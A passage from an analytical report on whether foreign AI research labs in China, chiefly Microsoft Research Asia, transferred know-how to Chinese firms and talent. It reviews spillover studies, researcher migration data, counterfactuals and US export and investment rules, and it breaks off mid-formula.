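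*How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?* (Ma and Zhang, 2025) estimates that without multinational production and the resulting spillovers, the stock of ideas owned by China would be 30 percent smaller. Ma and Zhang started with patents that companies filed in China between 2000 and 2015. According to their 2024 draft, foreign parent companies filed 18 percent of these and their affiliates in China filed another 6 percent. The multinationals sold or licensed about 4 percent of their patents directly to domestic firms, and joint ventures held many others.

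Ma and Zhang then built a model of trade, production and invention in 62 countries, chose its settings to match real data, and calculated what would happen if multinationals disappeared from China. The headline figure depends heavily on the model. It was 36 percent in Ma and Zhang's 2023 draft, which used a two-region model, and 27 percent in the 2024 draft.

Most of the loss in the 2024 calculation comes from the end of quid pro quo transfers. The stock of ideas that domestic firms develop themselves would be about 6 percent larger without multinationals, because Chinese firms would face less competition and earn more from inventing. When Ma and Zhang kept the multinationals and removed only the spillovers, this stock fell by 10.6 percent. That fall is a better measure of what Chinese firms learn from having foreign companies nearby than the 30 percent figure, though it covers every route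 of learning, not just trained people.

Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, provide more direct evidence from the car industry. They compared cars on many separate aspects of quality and found that Chinese carmakers tended to become good at the same things as their foreign partners. If a partner's cars had unusually good brakes, for example, we'd expect the Chinese company's own models to improve most in braking. Their analysis suggests that workers changing employers and shared suppliers both helped spread the knowledge. The ownership ties were part of a policy designed to extract know-how, but they contributed only 8.3 percent of the improvement in these companies' own models between 2001 and 2014, relative to models from Chinese carmakers with no foreign partner.

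The knowledge can also spread beyond the partner. *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) finds that joint ventures with American companies transfer technology to Chinese firms and lead to more competition later. Each American company considers the risk to its own profits but ignores the harm to other American firms.

A company that owns its lab outright has no local partner with a claim on its technology. Zhao notes that nearly all the multinationals' research labs covered by the 2002 interviews were set up after China lifted its restrictions on full foreign ownership. We therefore can't apply the 30 percent estimate to AI labs such as Microsoft's, which may pass on a lot through former staff but have no duty to share technology with a local partner.

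### Productivity near American factories

Gong (2019), in *The Local Technology Spillovers of Multinational Firms*, measured productivity instead of patents. Gong matched 210 American companies with their 325 manufacturing subsidiaries in China, and tested whether Chinese firms in the same counties as the subsidiaries became more productive between 2000 and 2007 when the American parents invented more at home.

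A boom in world demand could make American companies invent more and Chinese firms produce more at the same time, even if no learning took place. To avoid this problem, Gong used changes in American states' research tax credits. Arizona's cut to its credit in 2001, for example, made research there more expensive but had no obvious direct effect on a factory in Guangdong.

A 10 percent increase in the technology available through local American subsidiaries made nearby Chinese firms about 2.5 percent more productive, although the true figure could be from 0.2 to 4.8 percent. The subsidiaries gained about 3.8 percent when their parent companies' stock of patents grew by 10 percent.

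Firms with more absorptive capacity gained more. Those that paid above the median wage for their industry, which Gong uses as a rough sign of skilled staff, gained about 3.3 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for other firms. Firms that had introduced new products gained more than those that had not, by a similar margin. *The local technology spillovers of multinational firms* (2023), the published version of Gong's study, reaches the same conclusion about wages and innovation.

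The gains were clearest among suppliers and customers of the American subsidiaries. Firms in the same industry produced more, but Gong could not tell whether their productivity had risen. A multinational has good reason to help a supplier make better parts but little reason to help a competitor.

Gong's study is about factories, so the gains may have come from better components or quality control rather than research skills. Gong also did not track workers who changed jobs. Gong assumes that knowledge spreads through contact between employees of the subsidiaries and local firms, but the data do not show who met whom or what they learned.

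### How can all of these results be true?

Suppose an engineer leaves a foreign lab in Beijing for a Chinese phone company and builds a better speech recogniser there. She knows her former employer's patents well, so she chooses a technique that avoids them. Her new company becomes more productive, but it doesn't buy or cite any of the lab's patents. Gong's method could detect this transfer if it happened on a large enough scale. Li's method would miss it, or even count it as evidence of less learning.

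In Ma and Zhang's 2023 draft, patents held by multinationals and their affiliates received an average of 0.36 citations from domestic patents, compared with 0.69 for all patents. Yet in the same data, domestic firms invented more when multinationals brought in patents from technologies close to the domestic firms' own. In Gong's study, a typical advance in closely related American technology raised local firms' productivity by almost 10 percent, but it increased invention patents at the more productive firms by only about half a percent more than at other firms. A study that counted only patents would have missed most of the benefit. *The Impact of Foreign Direct Investment on Innovation* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses both patent filings and citations to study foreign investment in China, which is better than relying on citations alone.

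The studies also examine different events. Li compared the years before and after a company began research in China, while Gong studied what happened when companies already there improved their technology. Gong found that local firms benefited from better foreign technology but did worse, on average, where foreign companies had a larger share of employment. A multinational's arrival can therefore hurt local competitors while its later inventions help them or their neighbours.

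How much is learned also depends on which firm is learning. Li's startup avoided a powerful company's patent because it did not want to provoke that company, while a supplier in Gong's data could use a customer's know-how with the customer's approval. This fits what Crescenzi and colleagues found worldwide, that domestic firms gained nothing when the foreign company was a technology leader. An AI lab's closest Chinese competitors may therefore learn less from its inventions than a hospital software company does, unless they hire the lab's staff.

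Some of the disagreement remains. Li's result may be partly due to chance because it rests on few citations, and nobody has repeated the test with the many more US patents that Chinese companies have filed since. If the effect is real, it shows that Chinese firms built less on the foreign companies' patented inventions. That is useful to know about phones and chips, but much less useful for AI, where patents record so little of the research. Of these studies, only the car study used data on workers changing jobs, and it found that those workers helped spread the foreign companies' knowledge.

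## How much flows back to the company and its home country?

Companies defend their overseas labs by pointing to the talent they gain. That talent can benefit the company or its home country when the company uses a lab's research in its products, when researchers move from the lab to the home country, or when the company keeps learning from people who have left. Almost all the evidence on products comes from the companies. The data on where researchers work are better, but they rarely identify people from overseas labs.

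### Research that reached products

Microsoft has published the most about this. In November 2003, when the Beijing lab had 150 researchers, Microsoft counted 72 of its technologies in the company's products. Philstar's *Microsoft Research Asia bares new breakthroughs* gives a total of 201 from around the time of Windows Vista. Rashid and Hon (2010), who ran Microsoft Research and the Beijing lab, put it at more than 300, and Microsoft (2014) at more than 360. (Philstar also quotes the lab's head as claiming 25,000 interns and 12,000 papers. Both are roughly ten times too high to fit Microsoft's other figures, but 201 fits well.)

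These totals imply about 14 new technologies a year up to 2003, about 33 a year from 2003 to 2010, and about 15 a year after that. The slowdown may be real, or Microsoft may have changed how it counted. A minor algorithm also counts as much as a major feature in these totals.

Individual cases are more informative. One is AutoMovie, the automatic editor of home videos that Microsoft built into Movie Maker. The product team in Redmond had wanted such a feature for years. Researchers in Beijing studied amateur footage and noticed that when people pan across a scene and then hold the camera still, they have usually found something interesting. The software kept shots like these and cut the video to the beat of a song. Ian Mercer, who managed Movie Maker, tried it on 40 minutes of a friend's rambling holiday video and got five good minutes. He said that Microsoft had been losing product reviews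 to its competitors and was now winning them, partly because of AutoMovie.

The lab also worked on the Tablet PC, which let people write on the screen with a pen. The computer had to separate writing from drawing before it could recognise the words, and Jian Wang's team in Beijing wrote algorithms that did this by analysing every stroke. A manager on the product called the team's contribution vital. Wang later left and built Alibaba's cloud business, so both Microsoft and a Chinese competitor benefited from his time at the lab.

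Microsoft also gained a way of organising research from its Beijing lab, which employed developers to ask product teams what they needed and then help researchers build prototypes. Other Microsoft labs later set up similar teams. In 2003 the company opened its Advanced Technology Center in Beijing to turn more of the lab's work into products, though dozens of the centre's engineers later joined Xiaomi.

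According to a yearly review by Microsoft, later examples include software that helped Kinect, the Xbox motion sensor, identify its users, and a redesign of the system behind Bing's search index. More recently, Microsoft has credited its Asia-Pacific research and development group with innovations in Copilot, Azure, Windows and Bing. That group includes product engineers as well as the lab's researchers.

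These claims come from Microsoft, whose product managers were praising colleagues on the company's own news site. Outsiders could confirm that Movie Maker had the feature, but not how much it was worth. Sheehan, writing for MacroPolo, also credits the lab with advances in Windows, Xbox graphics and the typing of Chinese characters, but doesn't estimate their value. Revenue would be a better measure than a count of technologies, but companies rarely attribute revenue to a single lab. Amazon's Shanghai lab is an exception.

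ResNet, the lab's most famous research, may have brought Microsoft little direct benefit. Sheehan thinks it gave the company only a brief lead over its competitors. He thinks Microsoft probably gained more in recruitment, because the paper made the lab more attractive to the next generation of graduates.

Meta's clearest return came from Paris, where two future founders of Mistral helped create Meta's LLaMA models. Meta kept the models after the two researchers left. Google's return from DeepMind is probably the largest of all, since the London-based lab now leads the development of Google's main AI models. But teams in several countries share that work, so nobody can say how much of Google's return comes from London.

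### Do researchers move to the home country and stay?

Some people move from overseas labs to headquarters. Microsoft brought Kai-Fu Lee to the United States in 2000, and Google has recently gathered several of DeepMind's leaders in California. No company seems to have published how many of its overseas researchers make this move. The closest available evidence is research on Chinese AI scientists in general.

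Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, began with 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were at American universities or companies. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of the 41 worked for one of seven technology giants, including Google and Microsoft.

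The 87 percent who stayed could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent in truth, given a sample of 100, but it is close to the historical rate. About 90 percent of Chinese students who earned American doctorates had stayed for the long term. Many people had expected far more researchers to leave after visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of espionage cases, many of which collapsed.

The ten who went to China matter more than one would expect from their number. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Zhilin Yang, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to start Moonshot AI. Its Kimi models are among the best available to download, and many American startups now build on them. The United States would have scored worse in this study if it had kept Yang and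 lost five average researchers instead, but it might have been better off.

The study also covers only people who were already in the United States in 2019, and fewer researchers have followed them. In 2019, 37 percent of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked at institutions in China. That share rose to 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Among NeurIPS authors of every origin, 41 percent now work in China and 34 percent in the United States, compared with 27 percent in China and 46 percent in the United States in 2022. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, cites a Stanford report that also found the flow of technology experts to the United States slowing to a trickle.

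A change of method may explain part of this shift. The earlier editions used small random samples, while the 2025 edition traced more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors, using career histories that researchers had entered themselves on a conference website (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). If researchers in one country fill in their histories more carefully than those in another, the count will favour that country. But the bias would have to be very large to account for a swing of this size.

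The United States still depends heavily on Chinese researchers. Their share of its NeurIPS authors rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, even though a larger proportion of Chinese researchers were staying in China. This was possible because China trained more of the world's top researchers, 57 percent in 2025 compared with 46 percent in 2022. On these figures, Chinese researchers working outside China made up about 18 percent of all authors in 2025, slightly less than the 20 percent in 2022.

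The Carnegie Endowment also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures appear to be the number of researchers who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, so they may reflect decades of moves rather than one year's migration. Carnegie's 30 to 1 "balance of talent flows" similarly compares where researchers studied with where they work. For every American-educated researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-educated ones work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

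Data on DeepSeek give the opposite impression, but they can't be used to estimate how often Chinese researchers leave the United States. They cover only people who helped write a Chinese company's papers, and we would expect most of those people to be in China. In an update for the Hoover Institution (2026), Johnston and Zegart examined the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. So did most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is much better for estimating how often researchers leave, because they chose it before anyone knew who would.

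Most of the people in these studies never worked at an overseas lab, and the more direct evidence is very limited. Nearly half of the MSRA fellows from Chinese universities whom MacroPolo traced later worked abroad, and one of ResNet's four authors moved to the United States. A proper count would also subtract the people a lab draws out of the home country. Microsoft's Beijing lab recruited senior scientists from the United States in its first year, and it might have taken several years of transfers to Redmond to make up for them.

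### What a company learns from people who leave

A company may keep learning from employees after they leave. Oettl and Agrawal (2008), in *International labor mobility and knowledge flow externalities*, tested this with patents. Suppose an inventor leaves Siemens in Germany for IBM in Canada. She gets to know engineers at IBM and elsewhere in Canada but stays in touch with people at Siemens, who may learn about Canadian work through her. If so, Siemens should start citing more Canadian patents.

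Oettl and Agrawal searched about 3.2 million US patents for inventors whose names appeared first in one country and later in another, on patents in similar fields. They paired each firm that lost an inventor with the country the inventor moved to, then followed 2,143 pairs from 1980 to 2000 to see whether each pair's citations rose in the year after a move. They excluded inventors' citations of their own earlier patents and adjusted for how much each side patented and how similar their technologies were. The table uses the Siemens example to show the average results.

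| Who cites more | Whose patents | Increase per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventors in Canada, apart from IBM's | Siemens | about 4% |
| Siemens | Inventors in Canada | about 3% |
| Siemens | IBM, the new employer | about 4% |
| IBM in Germany, if she had moved from there instead | IBM in Canada | 6 to 8% |

A firm in the study cited patents from the inventor's new country about 19 times a year on average, so a 3 percent increase is just over half a citation a year. Patents from the new country cited the firm's patents about one more time. So knowledge flows back to the firm that lost the inventor, but one departure makes very little difference. A lab with hundreds of alumni abroad might notice the effect.

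Oettl and Agrawal were surprised that an inventor's move within one company had only about twice the effect of a move between companies such as Siemens and IBM (last row of the table). One might expect a much bigger difference, because when both offices have the same owner, managers can arrange visits, share documents and tell people to help each other. One explanation is that useful knowledge travels mainly between people who know each other, and managers can do little to direct it. Another is that the company already shared knowledge well between its offices, so one more transfer added little. Oettl and Agrawal could not tell which was right, and said they had a "mixed reaction" to the result.

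Applied to an overseas lab, the within-company figure implies that sending a researcher from Redmond to Beijing should lead Redmond to use more of Beijing's work. Bringing someone from Beijing to Redmond may increase that use even more. In the same calculation, each inventor who moved in that direction was associated with about 9 percent more citations, compared with about 6 percent for each one sent out, although the difference could be due to chance.

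These are correlations, as Oettl and Agrawal acknowledge. A firm may hire foreign inventors because it already builds on their former employer's work. The sample is also a poor match for today's AI labs. It includes only firms that had patented something between 1975 and 1979, which rules out Google and almost certainly Microsoft, and it contains 32 moves into China but none out of it. The study also would not count the kind of move that worries critics most, such as a researcher leaving Microsoft's Beijing lab for Baidu's Beijing office, because the researcher crosses no border.

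Oettl and Agrawal advise companies to stay in touch with former employees, as consulting firms do by holding alumni events. MSRA's alumni association could help Microsoft do this. But when a Microsoft researcher talks to a former colleague at ByteDance, ByteDance can benefit just as easily.

### Is the company's gain also the country's?

A company and its home country can gain from different things. When Kaiming He, ResNet's lead author, left Microsoft for Facebook in California, Microsoft lost one of its best researchers but the United States gained him. When the Beijing lab improved Windows, Microsoft earned more, and some of that money went to American shareholders, workers and tax collectors, but the people who knew how to do the work were still in Beijing. The lab's growing reputation among Chinese graduates also helped Microsoft, but it may have given some of them a reason not to move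 to America.

Microsoft has presented its former interns' moves to other employers as an achievement, while American critics regard them as a drawback. Harry Shum, then the lab's head, told Philstar that former interns had gone on to work in government and at other technology companies, "carrying with them what they have learned". This could win Microsoft goodwill in China, but it would do little to reassure a senator worried about the Chinese military.

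Companies may also bring fewer people home than would be best for the country. Oettl and Agrawal point out that a firm recruits foreign inventors only when it benefits itself, and ignores what its neighbours learn from them. Suppose a researcher would be worth $1 million a year to Microsoft in Beijing but only $900,000 in Redmond, after the extra pay and visa costs. Microsoft would leave her in Beijing. But if other American companies would gain $200,000 from having her nearby, the United States would do better with her in Redmond, even if we count all of Microsoft's profit as American. Oettl and Agrawal suggest that governments use subsidies or tax breaks to reduce the cost of recruiting such people, whereas the new American visa fees would increase it.

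## Would the host country have built its AI industry without these labs?

How much an overseas lab added to the host country depends on what would have happened without it. Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) deserves a lot of blame from its American critics and a lot of credit from its Chinese admirers if China's AI industry would have arrived ten years later without it, but little of either if the industry would be much the same today.

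An alumni list doesn't show how many of the people on it would have had similar careers without the lab. Suppose 40 of the 100 most senior AI people in a country once worked at the same foreign lab. The lab could have added as few as five of them, if the other 35 would have reached similar jobs through a university or a local company, or as many as 35, if only five would have. The Foundation for American Innovation doesn't account for this when it cites DeepSeek's Microsoft-trained engineers as evidence that Microsoft advanced the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions. An alumni list can also understate a lab's importance, because it omits the people whom the alumni later taught.

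### If Microsoft had never opened the lab

In the MacroPolo study of ResNet's authors, Matt Sheehan imagines a history in which Microsoft never opened its Beijing lab in 1998. He thinks it "seems clear" that this would have significantly delayed the rise of AI in China, but he gives no data and doesn't estimate the length of the delay. The industry expert quoted by Heston and Zwetsloot said much the same. Both are informed opinions, and nobody has measured the delay.

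Without the lab, China's AI industry would plausibly have developed later. In 1998, few people in China could have taught a new graduate to do research of an international standard, and some of the senior scientists whom Kai-Fu Lee brought from America might otherwise have stayed there.

Other parts of the industry did not depend on Microsoft. Robin Li founded Baidu in 2000 after working for an American search company, and neither Alibaba nor Tencent began as an MSRA project. These companies would have had the money, the data and a reason to invest in AI without the lab. Other foreign companies were also doing research in China by 2002, when Zhao interviewed researchers at several multinationals' labs in Beijing and Shanghai.

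The effect of a lab depends heavily on how many researchers the country already has. Suppose a country has 100 able AI researchers, and the number grows by 25 percent a year because they train students. A lab that adds another 100 puts the country about three years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the country already has 10,000 researchers, the same addition puts it ahead by just over two weeks. This calculation treats all researchers as equally good, and the three-year lead would shrink over time if growth depended more on government spending than on the supply of teachers. But it suggests how one lab could have mattered greatly in 1998 and very little 25 years later.

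Ma and Zhang estimate that China's stock of ideas would be 30 percent smaller without multinationals. This is the closest thing to a calculated counterfactual, but their model removes every multinational from China, so it can't isolate the effect of one lab.

### If Microsoft had closed it in 2012

In Sheehan's alternative history, worried American officials force Microsoft to close the lab in 2012. By then, Kaiming He and Jian Sun had been doing research together for three years. They might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters and published ResNet there, and Sun might have kept working for American companies instead of joining Megvii. They might have gone to Baidu, which founded China's first institute for deep learning in 2013. Or they might have joined a government or military lab that kept the method secret.

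Microsoft's later attempts to move people out of China give some idea of how many would have left. In 2023 the company reportedly planned to transfer 20 to 40 staff from Beijing to Vancouver, though it disputed the number. According to Techcouver (2023), some researchers turned down Chinese internet companies and applied for Canadian visas. A year later Microsoft offered to relocate 700 to 800 employees, mostly engineers, to countries such as the United States, Ireland and Australia (Semafor, *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions*). But China Money Network reports that many refused to leave.

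More of the researchers would probably have left China in 2012, when Chinese companies had few research jobs. He and Sun might still have stopped working together, as they later did.

The secret lab is the least likely of Sheehan's three outcomes, because both men had made their names by publishing, and Sun went on publishing at Megvii. Secrecy also might not have kept the idea from others for long, since three researchers in Switzerland had published a related design, *Highway Networks*, about seven months before ResNet.

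Closing the lab would have affected ResNet's other two authors more, because Xiangyu Zhang and Shaoqing Ren joined the work later, as interns, and would have missed training there altogether. Closing it would not have affected the thousands of interns the lab had already trained, or Jian Wang, who had left for Alibaba in 2008.

A real closure could provide better evidence. In July 2025 a scientist at Amazon's Shanghai AI lab announced that the company was dissolving it, according to TechNode's *Amazon to shut down Shanghai AI research lab amid US-China tensions* (2025). The lab had opened in 2018 and helped build the Deep Graph Library, a free tool for building AI that learns from networks of connected data. Researchers could test Sheehan's guesses by tracing where the lab's staff went next, although the lab was small.

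### Who trained DeepSeek's researchers?

Chinese universities are the most obvious alternative to foreign labs as a source of trained researchers. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to trace the careers of researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of those they could trace, 111 (55 percent) had spent their whole careers in China. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and its institutes accounted for 53 researchers, Peking University for 21 and Tsinghua for 16.

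Only 17 of the 499 institutions in these careers were private companies. This is weak evidence that company labs taught DeepSeek's staff very little, because OpenAlex records only the affiliations that researchers give on their papers. It misses time spent at a company by interns who publish under a university's name and by engineers who publish nothing. It also can't show that a student's professor once worked at MSRA.

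The foreign affiliations are less reliable than the Chinese ones. Zhenda Xie is probably not the only author whom OpenAlex confused with a namesake, since the American list includes a medical centre, a fuel cell manufacturer and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. Zegart and Johnston also describe DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, describes his background as entirely local. Liang said in the interview that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas.

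Wrongly added foreign affiliations can only lower the number of authors who appear to have spent their whole careers in China, so the true share may well be above 55 percent. But the study would also miss a year abroad that produced no papers, which would make the share look too high.

The Hoover Institution update of June 2026 added the papers on two newer DeepSeek models, V3.2 and V4. The share with purely Chinese careers barely changed, at 145 of 271 authors, or 53.5 percent. The number with any American affiliation rose to 80, about 30 percent. Only ten of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. DeepSeek may have depended on people with foreign experience for its most important work. But people who publish a lot are also more likely to be confused with somebody else in OpenAlex, which could produce the same pattern.

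Even with these errors, the study is good evidence that by 2024 a Chinese company could build a leading model with a team trained mostly in China. It is much weaker evidence about where that team's skills came from, because many of its members could have learned from teachers MSRA had trained.

### People who came back

Returnees, people who worked or studied abroad and then went home, are another source of know-how. They had founded around a quarter of the high-tech companies in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, according to a 2011 estimate cited in *Returnees and Innovation* (Qiao, Ascani and colleagues, 2025). The paper itself covers 2,499 companies listed on Chinese stock markets between 2002 and 2016. The researchers used LinkedIn profiles to find returnees among ordinary employees and technical staff, and a financial database to find those among managers and directors.

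Companies where returnees' share of all employees was 0.22 percentage points higher applied for 17 percent more Chinese patents. For technical staff, a share 0.08 points higher went with 10.6 percent more applications. In a company of 10,000 people, 0.22 points is only 22 employees, and it would be surprising if so few people were responsible for a sixth more patents. LinkedIn misses most Chinese workers, so each returnee in the data may stand for several others. Companies already expanding their research may also attract returnees, and Qiao and colleagues warn against assuming cause and effect.

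Returnee managers made no difference to the number of Chinese patents, but they were associated with more American patents. Returnee employees and technical staff were not. Qiao and colleagues think filing abroad is a strategic decision that requires a manager's experience.

Other studies found a larger role for managers. *Intellectual Returnees as Drivers of Indigenous Innovation* (Luo, Lovely and Popp, 2013) found that Chinese solar companies with returnees in leadership had more patents, and that returnees also promoted innovation at neighbouring firms. *Bridging the Divide*, in the Journal of Management Studies, found that returnee leaders also increased innovation at listed companies, but less at those with strong political connections. The head of a young solar company may also be its best engineer, which is seldom true of a director at a large state-owned company.

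The finding most relevant to overseas labs is that work abroad mattered more than study abroad. MSRA let Chinese graduates work for an American company without leaving Beijing, and Qiao and colleagues would not count these people as returnees. Without the lab, some would have gone to America for that experience, and Sheehan and Zhuang's stay rates suggest that most of them would not have come back. Returnees could therefore have replaced only part of what the lab did, at least until recently. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers are now going back to China.

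### Open models and Chinese company labs

Chinese developers can also learn from public research. A Carnegie researcher interviewed in *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) pointed out that the best results are on the internet for everyone, so ending collaboration with China would not cut off its access to them. Liang's interviewer said that most Chinese companies had copied the design of Meta's Llama models. Meta's Paris researchers had helped create the first Llama model, so work from a lab in France reached Chinese companies without anyone changing jobs.

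Liang thought copying Llama was reasonable for a company that wanted to launch a product quickly, but he also thought it left China behind. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing as the world's best to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the amount needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. This is one founder's rough guess, but it gives some idea of how much know-how Chinese companies had not been able to get from public papers and code by mid-2024.

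DeepSeek tried to close the gap with its own research. One of its young researchers thought of a new form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. A team spent months making it work, and it cut memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount. Liang said there are no secrets in technology, but copying it takes time and money. He valued the know-how his staff gained more than keeping the result secret.

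Chinese company labs now train people for each other, much as MSRA once did for them. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main AI model team, Seed, in the past year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). A lab of roughly MSRA's size, with 300 staff who stay four years on average, would lose about 75 people a year. Seed alone is therefore losing almost as many trained people as all of MSRA might, and the people leaving Seed have worked on more recent models. These labs are not fully independent of Microsoft, though, because MSRA alumni helped build several of them.

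### When did expertise stop being scarce?

Three developments suggest that able AI researchers became plentiful in China around 2020, give or take a few years. Baidu's institute gave deep learning researchers a Chinese employer in 2013. In the Carnegie data, the share of leading Chinese-educated AI researchers who worked in China passed half between 2019 and 2022. DeepSeek built V2 with a local team in 2024.

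A country can have plenty of AI researchers and still lack people with a particular skill. If Liang was right about the fourfold gap, few people in China in 2024 knew how to train a large model as efficiently as the best foreign developers, and an engineer who did would have been very valuable. Engineers are unlikely to have learned this at MSRA recently, because American export controls limit what Microsoft's staff in China can work with. Those limits are one reason the company tried to move its best people elsewhere.

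The lab therefore probably made its largest difference between 1998 and the early 2010s. Sheehan notes that American policymakers were not worried about Chinese AI in the lab's founding years. By the time Senator Hawley called for the lab's closure in 2024, Chinese universities and companies could do most of what it did.

### Are other countries where China was in 1998?

Google's lab in Ghana may not have the same effect as MSRA, even though countries with little AI research today have the same shortage of experienced teachers that China had. China in 1998 had very large technical universities, hundreds of Chinese-born scientists working in American labs and a domestic market big enough to support companies like Baidu. Lee could fill a lab with outstanding graduates who mainly needed to learn how to do research. In separate patent studies, Blit and Ahn and colleagues also found that host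 countries learned more when they already had some strength in the technology.

Today, a new lab's alumni can download powerful models and read nearly all of the older research, which makes it much easier to start a company that applies AI. But building a leading model has become far harder. According to ChinaTechNews, recruiters told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that only about a dozen companies in China can still afford to spend heavily on training such models. Someone who learned to train large models in Accra would probably have to emigrate to use the skill.

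India is a closer match for China in 1998 because it has strong technical institutes, a large domestic market and many scientists abroad. Microsoft has run a research lab in Bangalore since 2005, but no Indian company is among the leading developers of AI models. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Microsoft's Beijing lab was the main reason for China's rise in AI.

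## Can the transfer be limited without losing the talent?

Microsoft has kept its Beijing lab open by limiting what people there can work on and by offering to move some of its China staff abroad. Governments have other tools, including export controls, investment rules and limits on travel. Most of these work better on documents, machines and money than on what people have already learned.

### Microsoft's rules for the Beijing lab

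Researchers in China could not join the small Microsoft teams that had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Weise's article in The New York Times. Microsoft said it also restricted the lab's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media (images, sound or video made by AI). It did not hire or work with students and researchers from universities affiliated with China's military.

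People who test a model before its release learn where it fails and which products it makes possible, months before competitors do. Keeping the Beijing staff off those teams stopped them from taking that knowledge to a Chinese employer. They would not have learned how to train GPT-4 anyway, because OpenAI built it. The rule also hurts Microsoft, because researchers can't help build products on a model they haven't seen, and ambitious graduates may prefer an employer that lets them use the best systems.

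Limits on research subjects are easier to get around because skills carry over from one subject to another, as they did when two of ResNet's authors joined the facial recognition company Megvii. An engineer who has trained networks only on animal photos can fairly quickly learn to train one on faces.

The university ban covers interns too. ChinAI's *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities*, which translates a Chinese article, reports that the lab stopped taking students from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with long-standing military ties. Yu Wu, who worked on DeepSeek's R1, appears to have come to the lab from Beihang University, one of the seven, so an earlier ban would probably have kept out at least one important DeepSeek researcher. But none of ResNet's four authors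 had studied at any of these universities, and the ban has no effect on where people go after they leave the lab.

Outsiders know about these limits only from Microsoft and from employees who spoke anonymously, and nobody has published an independent check of how well they work. American officials were not fully reassured. They asked Microsoft whether it could go on running a 200-person advanced technology lab in China, Weise reports. (The Dispatch's count of more than 300 may include more of the staff.)

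Microsoft opened a site in Vancouver partly in case more researchers had to leave China. Researchers there can freely use the computing power and OpenAI systems they need. Microsoft's strictest limit therefore depends on where people work, so a researcher from Beijing can escape it by moving to Canada.

### Deemed exports

American export law also takes nationality into account. Companies need a licence to send certain technology to certain countries. "Technology" here includes the information needed to develop or produce a listed item, such as an advanced chip, and a company can release it by showing an engineer a drawing or answering a question. If Microsoft releases controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in Redmond, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The same release in Vancouver is a deemed re-export, and in Beijing it is an ordinary export.

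Moving a Chinese researcher to Canada doesn't immediately free Microsoft from these rules, because they go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The researcher counts as Canadian only after becoming a permanent resident there. Someone with an American green card doesn't count as a foreign person.

The law exempts published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Company labs can use the fundamental research exemption as long as their researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to keep the results secret. Much of MSRA's best-known work would qualify. Suppose an intern working on a paper there learns from a supervisor how to rescue a failing experiment. The paper is exempt, and the advice probably is too, because it arose from research that the lab meant to publish.

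Without the exemption, universities and international labs might need a licence for an ordinary conversation between colleagues. But the exemption also means that export law has little effect on the kind of training that most worries critics of the Beijing lab. A lab that publishes less would lose some of this protection, though the government could still control only technology on its list.

That list has covered chips much more thoroughly than the skill of training models. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule added the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Even if the rule had stayed in place, it would have covered finished models but not an engineer's judgement about how to build another.

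Enforcement also becomes harder once someone leaves. An engineer who reveals controlled chip technology to a new employer in China may be breaking American law, but a conversation doesn't create a shipping record as exporting goods does.

### Outbound investment rules

Since January 2, 2025, the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI. The Treasury's explanation resembles critics' argument about overseas labs. The department says that American investors bring "intangible benefits" as well as money, including management help and access to talent networks (*Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, 2024).

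The US Treasury's outbound investment rules can apply to a lab because they cover a company that leases or develops property in China to start a business doing restricted work. *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024), a guide by the law firm Covington, concludes that the rules effectively regulate what companies can do in China, not just what they can invest in.

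Whether the current rules cover an AI project depends on its purpose and how much computing it uses. A company must notify the Treasury if the new business will use more than 10²³ operations to train a system, and may not go ahead if it will use more than 10²⁵. The rules can also cover systems trained with less computing if they are for uses such as mass surveillance, military work, cybersecurity or controlling robots.

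A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

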